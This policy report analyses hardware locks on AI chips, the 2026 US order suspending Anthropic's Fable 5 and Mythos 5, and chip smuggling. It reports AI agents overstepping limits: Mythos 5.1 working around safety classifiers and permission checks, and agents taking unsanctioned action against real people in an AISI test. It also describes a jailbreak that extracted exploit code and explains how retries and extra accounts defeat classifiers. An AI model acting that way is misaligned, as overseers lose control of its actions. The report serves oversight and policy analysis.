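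When a block's allowance runs out, the block stops its operation, and once enough blocks have done so, the chip's results are useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The main design keeps no secret key on the chip, so an attacker has no key to copy from it.

### Groups of chips that cannot grow

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit the fast connections that large training runs need. In the first, the maker assembles a fixed set of chips, called a pod. Each chip exchanges data at full speed only with others in its pod, and disables itself if it detects an added chip or altered firmware. The maker sets which chips belong to the pod at the factory, so nobody needs a key afterwards, but a broken chip is hard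 to replace.

In the second, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to and enforces a cap on the number of connections. A regulator or another trusted body holds the key that changes the cap. If that body lowers the cap, the chips cut any connections above it.

The H100 already has part of the necessary hardware, since it can encrypt the data it exchanges with its server's main processor. Similar circuits on the links between chips would let a keyholder decide which chips can read each other's data, but this restriction doesn't exist yet.

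According to Ansari, BIS once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second on communication outside the pod. Suppose 100 pods of 128 H100s train a model with 75 billion weights and process 16 million tokens at each step. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the calculation for each step takes about 1.4 seconds. If the limit applies to each pod as a whole, sending the 150 gigabytes of updates takes 150 seconds, so the chips are idle 99 per cent of the time.

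A developer can avoid most of this delay by exchanging updates less often. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained across several continents, synchronised it only once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, a 150-second exchange would waste about 6 per cent of the time. The regulator could respond with a lower limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 chips with just enough outside bandwidth to serve users. At 0.4 megabytes per second for each chip, as in the earlier example, a pod would get about 51 megabytes per second. The exchange would then take 49 minutes, longer than the 38 minutes of training between exchanges. Compressing the updates would shorten the exchange again. But INTELLECT-1 has only 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether infrequent exchanges and compression work as well for the largest models.

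Tampering also takes less work than it does with licences. An owner that compromised one chip in each pod could use those 100 chips to pass updates among all 12,800, while a smuggler would have to defeat the licence on every chip.

### A module with changeable rules

The third design adds a small secure computer, called a guarantee processor, to each AI chip or group of chips. An early proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), set two requirements: nobody should be able to bypass the checks without destroying the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* develops the design as follows:

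1. The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor sit in a sealed enclosure, and all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor.
2. The processor compares the chip's work with its rules, such as a requirement for safety features in training runs above a certain FLOP total. Processors on different chips exchange signed records, so they can count a run on thousands of chips as one.
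3. If the work breaks a rule, the processor blocks it.
4. The agreed parties change the rules by signing an update. They could require one every three months, for example, and the processor would block any chip that missed it.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also blow fuses in the AI chip to destroy it.

The owner could hold the signing key alone, or several states could share control so that no update takes effect without enough of their signatures.

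Engineers could start from open designs for secure processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, protected by ordinary locks, seals and cameras. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* estimates that reaching a very high standard of physical security will take several years. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

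Even a perfect module can monitor only the calculation, not what people do with the result. It can't distinguish someone looking for software flaws to repair them from someone looking for flaws to exploit.

### What works on existing chips

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-step scale. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build the "speculative" ones.

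| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 | Could it use existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal licences based on reported compute | Currently deployable | Yes |
| Cluster limits in outside network equipment | Near-term | Yes |
| Signed statements from commercial secure hardware | Near-term | Yes, on chips such as the H100 |
| FLOP meters on the chip | Requires R&D | Partly; the H100's counters are easy to tamper with |
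| Licences and off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D | No |
| Secure modules that verify claims | Requires R&D | Possibly, as an addition |
| Connection limits in the chip | Speculative | No |
| Training runs that several parties must approve with keys | Speculative | Unclear |

Petrie's firmware licence falls between the near-term and R&D ratings. The H100 has the security features the licence needs, but Nvidia did not design them to resist physical attack by the chip's owner. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the embedded off-switch or the guarantee processor, or tested either against physical attack.

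The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Still, the ratings suggest that the mechanisms Ansari considers most useful for a treaty are mostly the least developed.

### Replacing the installed stock

Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which then take another four years to become widespread. If development had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread by some time between late 2031 and early 2034. He estimates that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such designs only until some time between 2032 and 2036.

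The growth of the stock provides a rough check on the four years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a finding by Epoch AI that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had the limit from a certain date, and owners kept all their old chips, the unrestricted share of computing power after t months would be

2^(−t/10).

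This gives 50 per cent after ten months, 10 per cent after 33 months and about 4 per cent after four years. The four-year estimate therefore seems reasonable if growth continues and every manufacturer adds the limit.

But the old chips' share falls only because the total grows, and the old chips keep working. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If they were as fast as H100s, just 1 per cent of them could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at 40 per cent of peak speed, ten times as much as GPT-4's training took. The unrestricted stock would also grow while the limits were being developed, by a factor of 3.5 in 18 months or 28 in four years at the same rate. Firmware updates could add the limits to some of these chips sooner. Inspectors would have to monitor the rest until their owners scrapped them.

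### Breaking the lock

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded criminal groups could disturb the chip's voltage to make it skip a check, or measure its power use to extract a key. States could cut and rewire the circuits of individual chips, or secretly alter the design before manufacture.

Petrie's embedded blocks are meant to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to disable half of them, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 50 million delicate edits. At an hour each, one machine would need about 5,700 years. The budget comes to $100,000 per chip, well above the $61,500 that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for each H200, so a smuggler would do better to buy unrestricted chips as long as they are for sale.

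An attacker who found a flaw shared by all the blocks would not need to edit each one separately. Partly for this reason, Petrie proposes putting several different block designs on each chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against voltage and power-measurement attacks. The blocks could be larger, since even ten times as many transistors would use only 5 per cent of the chip.

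A secret change to the design is more dangerous because it could affect every chip from a factory. Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the audited design. This works only if the inspectors recognise the change.

### Who can refuse a renewal

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences. If the regulator lost its only copy, the chips would stop permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie would keep backups in several places and use different keys for different batches of chips. Licences that last for days would also give the regulator time to repair a broken connection. Dividing control among several bodies is another protection. If three of five bodies had to sign each licence, a thief would need three keys, and the chips would keep running even if two bodies lost theirs.

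Divided control is also relevant to the strongest political objection, that the seller's government could shut down a buyer's hospitals or power grid by refusing to renew chip licences. Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing off-switches. Much depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. If both Washington and Beijing had to sign every licence, each could shut down the other's chips. If either signature were enough, neither could shut down the other's chips alone, but each could break the agreement by continuing to license its own.

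Requiring three of five signatures, with three neutral signatories, avoids both outcomes because each rival would need support from at least two neutral states. The two governments would have to agree on who counts as neutral, and Ansari knows of no detailed design for sharing this power. A state that makes its own chips could also leave gradually by producing chips without the module. Secure modules that only verify and never block would avoid the shutdown problem but leave enforcement to governments.

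Licence requests raise a smaller worry about secrecy. In Petrie's 2025 design, each request sends out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, and the operator of an isolated data centre may fear that they contain hidden data.

### Buyers with other choices

Like location checks, built-in limits could cost manufacturers sales. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department reward manufacturers by exempting chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues add that Nvidia might use the limits itself, since some customers have trained AI on its cheaper gaming chips in breach of its terms.

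Chinese companies with BIS's approval can buy H200s without such limits, so they have no reason to choose a restricted H200. A restricted B300 might be more attractive because it has about 3.4 times the H200's TPP and they cannot otherwise lawfully import B300s. The Chinese government might still forbid companies to accept it.

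## Conditions on access to a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account within seconds, without needing a lock in the chip. The US Commerce Department used this ability for export control in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

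### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for potentially harmful cyber work and block the reply. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

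Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers helped Anthropic spend thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reprinted in the Miami Herald, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

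Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

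Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains why such a check is hard. Many requests reach the model automatically through other companies' software, and the developer may see only the company's account. An internet address suggests a user's location but not their nationality. Legion LegalTech, a Californian firm with programmers in Canada, would have had to sort its staff by nationality. If Anthropic had examined the documents of 100 million users and misjudged only one in 1,000, it would still have wrongly admitted or excluded 100,000 people.

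| Date in 2026 | Action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations from the Mythos 5 requirement | No customers | Listed organisations, including their foreign staff |
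| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with more to follow |

Lutnick's second letter replaced an impossible check of each user's nationality with a practical check against a list of approved organisations in an annex. It exempted those organisations' foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A listed electricity company could therefore let a French engineer use Mythos 5 without anyone checking her nationality.

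### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks maintained that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model and that the company refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

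Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, some much weaker than Fable 5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law. It warned that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases.

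Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, made the comparison with other models, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat it. The government has not published its own evaluation. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order withheld little from a foreign intelligence service that could already use Kimi. R Street Institute argues that all software has flaws that need patching, so a rule that treats each flaw as an emergency would never let a model stay on sale.

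*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities can reasonably stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later. A narrow jailbreak may also be an early sign of a broader one. But the suspension interrupted access for every customer, including those who were using the model to repair their own systems.

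Some critics suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. This weakens the political explanation somewhat, although Anthropic received an order with penalties rather than a request.

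### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, in BIS's regulations, lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, a ground that applies to China and Russia but not Canada. IAPP suggests that the order covered all foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

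Both provisions cover exports, and it is doubtful that answering a question over the internet is one. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

- The model's weights fit export law best, but they stay on the developer's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who handle the weights and leave ordinary users alone.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. Most answers contain nothing of the kind.
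- Access to the running model would cover every user, as the order did, but has the weakest legal basis.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order also conflicts with BIS's earlier opinions on remote access, on which companies have widely relied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the mere possibility of copying a model through its answers, which Commerce might cite, should not turn access into a release. It draws on the treatment of ordinary programs, where releasing the human-readable source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export but releasing the machine-readable version isn't, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source.

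BIS bases its November rule on remote computing on the argument that a new tenant changes the use of an exported chip. That argument would not help much here, because if Fable 5 runs on servers in Virginia, nobody has exported the chips.

No court settled the matter. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion sued on 23 June. Legion dropped its claims after the withdrawal. In a letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce for its technical evidence and its criteria for lifting the order, and asked whether it had followed the law's procedures for consulting other agencies and the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

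### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June made an open-ended order more like a conditional control. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic in the letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

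Some of these commitments are easier to check than others. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards, and the evaluators will know whether they got it. Anthropic also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but the government can't easily tell when the company fails to report one. To do so, it would need access to Anthropic's records or a second source, such as the Amazon researchers.

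There is no obvious standard for judging whether the promise to address risks has been kept. A company that fixes 19 of 20 reported flaws in a week might be doing well or badly, depending on what the remaining flaw allows an attacker to do. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the control, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In an interview on 1 September, Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). He may well have had good evidence, but a competitor couldn't learn from his remark what it would have to do to satisfy Commerce.

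Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A licence condition could use such a scale to require that a model have no known jailbreak above a certain severity. This is more realistic than requiring that it have none, since Anthropic believes no developer can currently make a model immune. If Anthropic's comparison with other models holds, the Amazon finding would get a low score for added capability. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be used to assess, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring.

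### What a 99 per cent block rate means

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique in the Amazon report and claims that the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 per cent. Ten times as many attempts get through at 99 per cent as at 99.9 per cent.

Anthropic did not give the number of attempts in its announcement. A tester can use the formula for sampling chips to calculate how many are needed. If none of 299 randomly chosen attempts gets through, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the classifier blocks at least 99 per cent of such attempts. To have the same confidence that it blocks at least 99.9 per cent, the tester would need 2,995 attempts, again with none getting through. The result applies only to attempts like those in the sample, not to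 a different jailbreak or an untested variation on this one.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and the new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is better evidence than a company's test of its own product, because CAISI is independent of Anthropic. But the praise covers the old safeguards, which Commerce had found inadequate on 12 June, so it can't explain why the department changed its mind.

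The test also doesn't address the risk on which Lutnick based his order, which was use by foreign military intelligence. A classifier screens requests without establishing who sent them, so its block rate can show that such users would get less help from the model, but not whether any of them are using it.

Someone who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a probability q of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the same formula gives the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds:

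1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Attempts | At a 99 per cent block rate | At a 99.9 per cent block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 | 9.6 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 300 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9 per cent | 63 per cent |

Success here means only that the classifier lets an answer through. Anthropic expects that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. A serious attack may also require several useful answers. If it requires five, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can retry each step needs about 500 attempts on average.

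The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the table's figures can be too high or too low as a result. A classifier may respond to the same words in nearly the same way each time. If 1 per cent of wordings always get through and the rest never do, someone who repeats one wording 300 times still has only a 1 per cent chance of success. A person who changes the request after each failure may have a better chance than the one in the table. Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request, which helps honest users understand what happened but also lets an attacker know to try something else.

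The developer can also limit the number of attempts, for example by closing an account after ten. At a 99 per cent block rate, and still assuming independence, the attacker then has a 9.6 per cent chance of success. If the same person can open 30 accounts, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Improving the classifier's block rate to 99.9 per cent would lower that to 26 per cent, while checking who opens accounts and limiting each person to one would lower it to 9.6 per cent.

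### Access by tier

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's invitation-only programme for organisations that use its strongest models in cyber defence. In early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz. Members get much stronger cyber capabilities than the public does. In its system card for the two models, a technical report on their abilities and safety tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scores far above the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Anthropic redirects Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An organisation that gets into Glasswing by deception would gain most of the capability that the public safeguards are meant to withhold.

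OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions. AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Because vetting users doesn't determine how the model will behave, even an approved user with honest intentions may need limits on which systems the model can reach.

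Suppose a water company asks for access to a model to look for flaws in its control software. The developer first checks the identity of the staff who will use the model and gives each of them a separate login. The developer can then trace a suspicious request to a person, unless someone has stolen or lent a password.

Next, the developer checks the company's registration, owners and business. It can easily confirm a real water company, but it should ask more questions of a newly founded security consultancy with no visible clients. A developer can examine 200 organisations more closely than it could examine millions of people. But a developer that relies on an organisation, as Commerce did on 26 June, also relies on that organisation's hiring and control over contractors.

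Purpose is harder to verify, because searching for a software flaw looks the same whether the company plans to fix it or exploit it. The developer might ask the company to prove that it runs the software it wants to test, and then refuse requests about anyone else's. This would restrict use to a declared target better than a promise to do only defensive work. But many companies run the same commercial software, so a flaw that the company finds in its own copy may also let it break into a rival's system.

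After access begins, the developer has to look for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. If a company deleted everything after 30 days and an auditor visited once every three months, about two-thirds of the records made since the last visit would be gone. Storing data longer would help investigators, but a breach would then expose more customers' secrets.

Classifier warnings alone are a poor reason to close a customer's account. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of them but flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 100 would be correct. A person would need to look at the pattern of the customer's requests first. Anthropic says its new classifier flags harmless coding work more often than the old one, but gives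 no rate.

Control over access is strongest when access has to be withdrawn. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours on 12 June, whereas BIS cannot switch off an H200 that has reached Shanghai. A user who loses access keeps any vulnerabilities and attack code the model has already supplied, but cannot ask it for more.

### Weights that someone has released

None of these conditions work once someone else has the model's weights. The classifiers that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 are separate from the underlying model, so a person with a stolen copy would not have to run them. Anthropic also could not see that person's requests or cut off their access.

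The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this risk by adding an entry for model weights to the US control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP unless the developer had published the weights. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would include Grok 4 but not GPT-4.

BIS was not enforcing entry 4E091 when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but the entry formally remained in the regulations until November, as Morrison Foerster explains. Even if enforced, it would not have covered ordinary users of Fable 5, because they received the model's answers and not its weights.

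A control on weights has to work before the first unauthorised copy leaves. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 billion bits per second, much less than the 90 minutes that Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's letter. A licensing officer would need evidence in advance, from both the developer and the recipient, showing who can open the files, whether the servers limit outgoing traffic, and whether one employee acting alone could make a copy.

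Evidence of deletion is weak. After a licence expires, an inspector can watch the recipient wipe a drive and confirm that it is empty, but nobody can search every other drive that might hold a copy. The January rule on licensed H200s has the same difficulty with weights trained on those chips.

Revoking a licence for weights also takes little from a dishonest recipient, who keeps the model. A buyer who only has access to a model would lose it, so the loss L in the inequality p × L > G includes the model. For a recipient of weights, L consists of fines, prosecution and lost future business, and a foreign government that has obtained the weights secretly may not care about any of these.

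### Who could check a developer continuously

Test results go out of date because developers change their safeguards. Anthropic replaced a classifier within three weeks of launching Fable 5. Claude Opus 5, a model from July, has the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that they allow more work on vulnerabilities in source code, according to its system card. The change may be sensible, but a block rate measured in June would not apply to the newer safeguards.

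Four kinds of outsider could check a developer over a longer period. Their powers are mostly voluntary.

| Checker | What it may examine | Basis of its rights | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | New models and safeguards, before release | Voluntary framework and company commitments | No, but Commerce can require a licence |
| UK AISI | Models that developers make available to it | Cooperation with developers | No |
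| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company, as far as it admits them | Company pledges | Only if the company agrees |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company's internal controls | Voluntary accord and a contract with the company | No |

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence, but Kessler warned in testimony to Congress that BIS can restrict the models of developers that don't take part. This threat gives CAISI more influence than it would have from its formal powers alone. After release, CAISI can test the public version like anyone else, but it depends largely on the company's reports to learn about misuse by customers.

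Government testers can learn the most when the developer switches off its filters, because they can then measure what a successful attacker would get. Such tests are risky. In its cyber evaluations, AISI disables some filters and gives models access to the open internet. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents in one of these tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). A government that demands such access as a condition must also secure its own laboratory.

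An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Under such a pledge, the company decides what the evaluators see. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei had gone further in June, when he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party".

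Some evidence is available only inside the company. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, or started other agents without such checks, in less than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. That could mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million completions. An outsider cannot confirm the rate without the logs. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was and did not test the models. An embedded evaluator could sample the logs itself and check whether the company reported every serious case to Commerce. It would need the right to choose the sample and to report a problem without the company's approval.

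The auditors are part of an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so an auditor can insist only on what its contract with the company allows. The auditor could check whether managers approved each change to a classifier and whether engineers tested it first. Such an audit can find careless procedures, but it will not discover a new jailbreak.

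Commerce could give these checkers firmer rights by writing those rights into the conditions of a licence, or of a letter like the one of 30 June. A developer that refused to give an evaluator the logs would then risk losing permission to serve foreign customers. The strength of that threat depends on Commerce's authority to regulate access. Legion's lawsuit might have tested that authority, but the company dropped the case.

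## What can be hidden and how it might be found

Inspectors can test a sample of declared chips, and a compute balance can put an upper limit on how much computing those chips did in secret, but both methods start from a list that the owner supplies. An owner who wants to break a rule can leave chips, buildings or copies of a model off that list. A few servers or a copied model would be easy to hide, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide.

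### Chips diverted to China

The largest known case of alleged chip smuggling is the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, which includes the allegations about replica servers. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

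The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors give a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server's cost, the company bought about 50,000 chips, and about 10,000 of them went to China in those weeks.

The case had not gone to trial by early December 2026. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for September 2027, and Chang is still a fugitive (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reports that the court moved his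 trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

The purchases were easy to see. The alleged front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). The alleged deception concerned where the servers went next, which a foreign investigator needs the seller's help to find out. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given the ministry's inquiry only limited cooperation, which the company disputes (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

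In a separate case, Taiwan's coast guard was investigating drug smuggling when it came across evidence that someone had illegally exported 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to buyers in China, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤*. Prosecutors have charged employees of Nvidia and Super Micro in Taiwan, and the Nvidia manager denies the charges. At eight chips per server, the servers contained 592 chips with about 32 million TPP, well over twice the amount that a foreign data centre may rent to restricted companies without a licence.

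In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s worth $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports. His company had almost no assets and received more than $50 million from people and companies with ties to China. The court unsealed his case on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

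### How many chips have gone missing

CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. AI Frontiers cites a somewhat lower figure of 100,000. Both estimates have wide ranges because nobody can observe the total.

Known cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled to China. The Super Micro and Texas cases, along with a Californian one involving $300 million in servers that Tom's Hardware mentions, total almost $3 billion. At $50,000 per chip, that is about 60,000 chips over some three years, if the allegations are true and all the goods reached China. Some did not, because US agents seized part of Hsu's stock. Investigators have presumably also missed some schemes, so the true total depends almost entirely on what share of the smuggled chips they found, which nobody knows. It would be 120,000 if they found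 half and 600,000 if they found a tenth.

Another method starts from production and subtracts the chips whose owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

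They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Many of the chips probably belong to universities and small companies that are hiding nothing. But the limit could also be too low, because a chip with a known buyer can still be missing. In the Super Micro case, the paperwork listed an owner for every server, so a count based on sales records would have included all of them as traced.

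### What gives a data centre away

Smuggled chips need a building, electricity and cooling before they can train a model. Construction is visible from above and usually requires permits. The chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. The operator also has to buy transformers, chillers and network equipment, and to hire people who know what the site is for.

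Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 1 kilowatt per H100. With cooling and the rest of the server, the figure is closer to 1.3 kilowatts. The table is based on 1.3 kilowatts per H100, training at 40 per cent of peak speed, and an average American home using about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

| H100s | Power | Electricity equal to | Possible training in a year | What would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
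| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1,100 homes | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Very little from outside |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 11,000 homes | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Large cooling plant on a small building |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 110,000 homes | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Construction, grid connection, cooling and purchases |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it produces enough heat to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building this small gives an analyst good reason to look further.

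An operator with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

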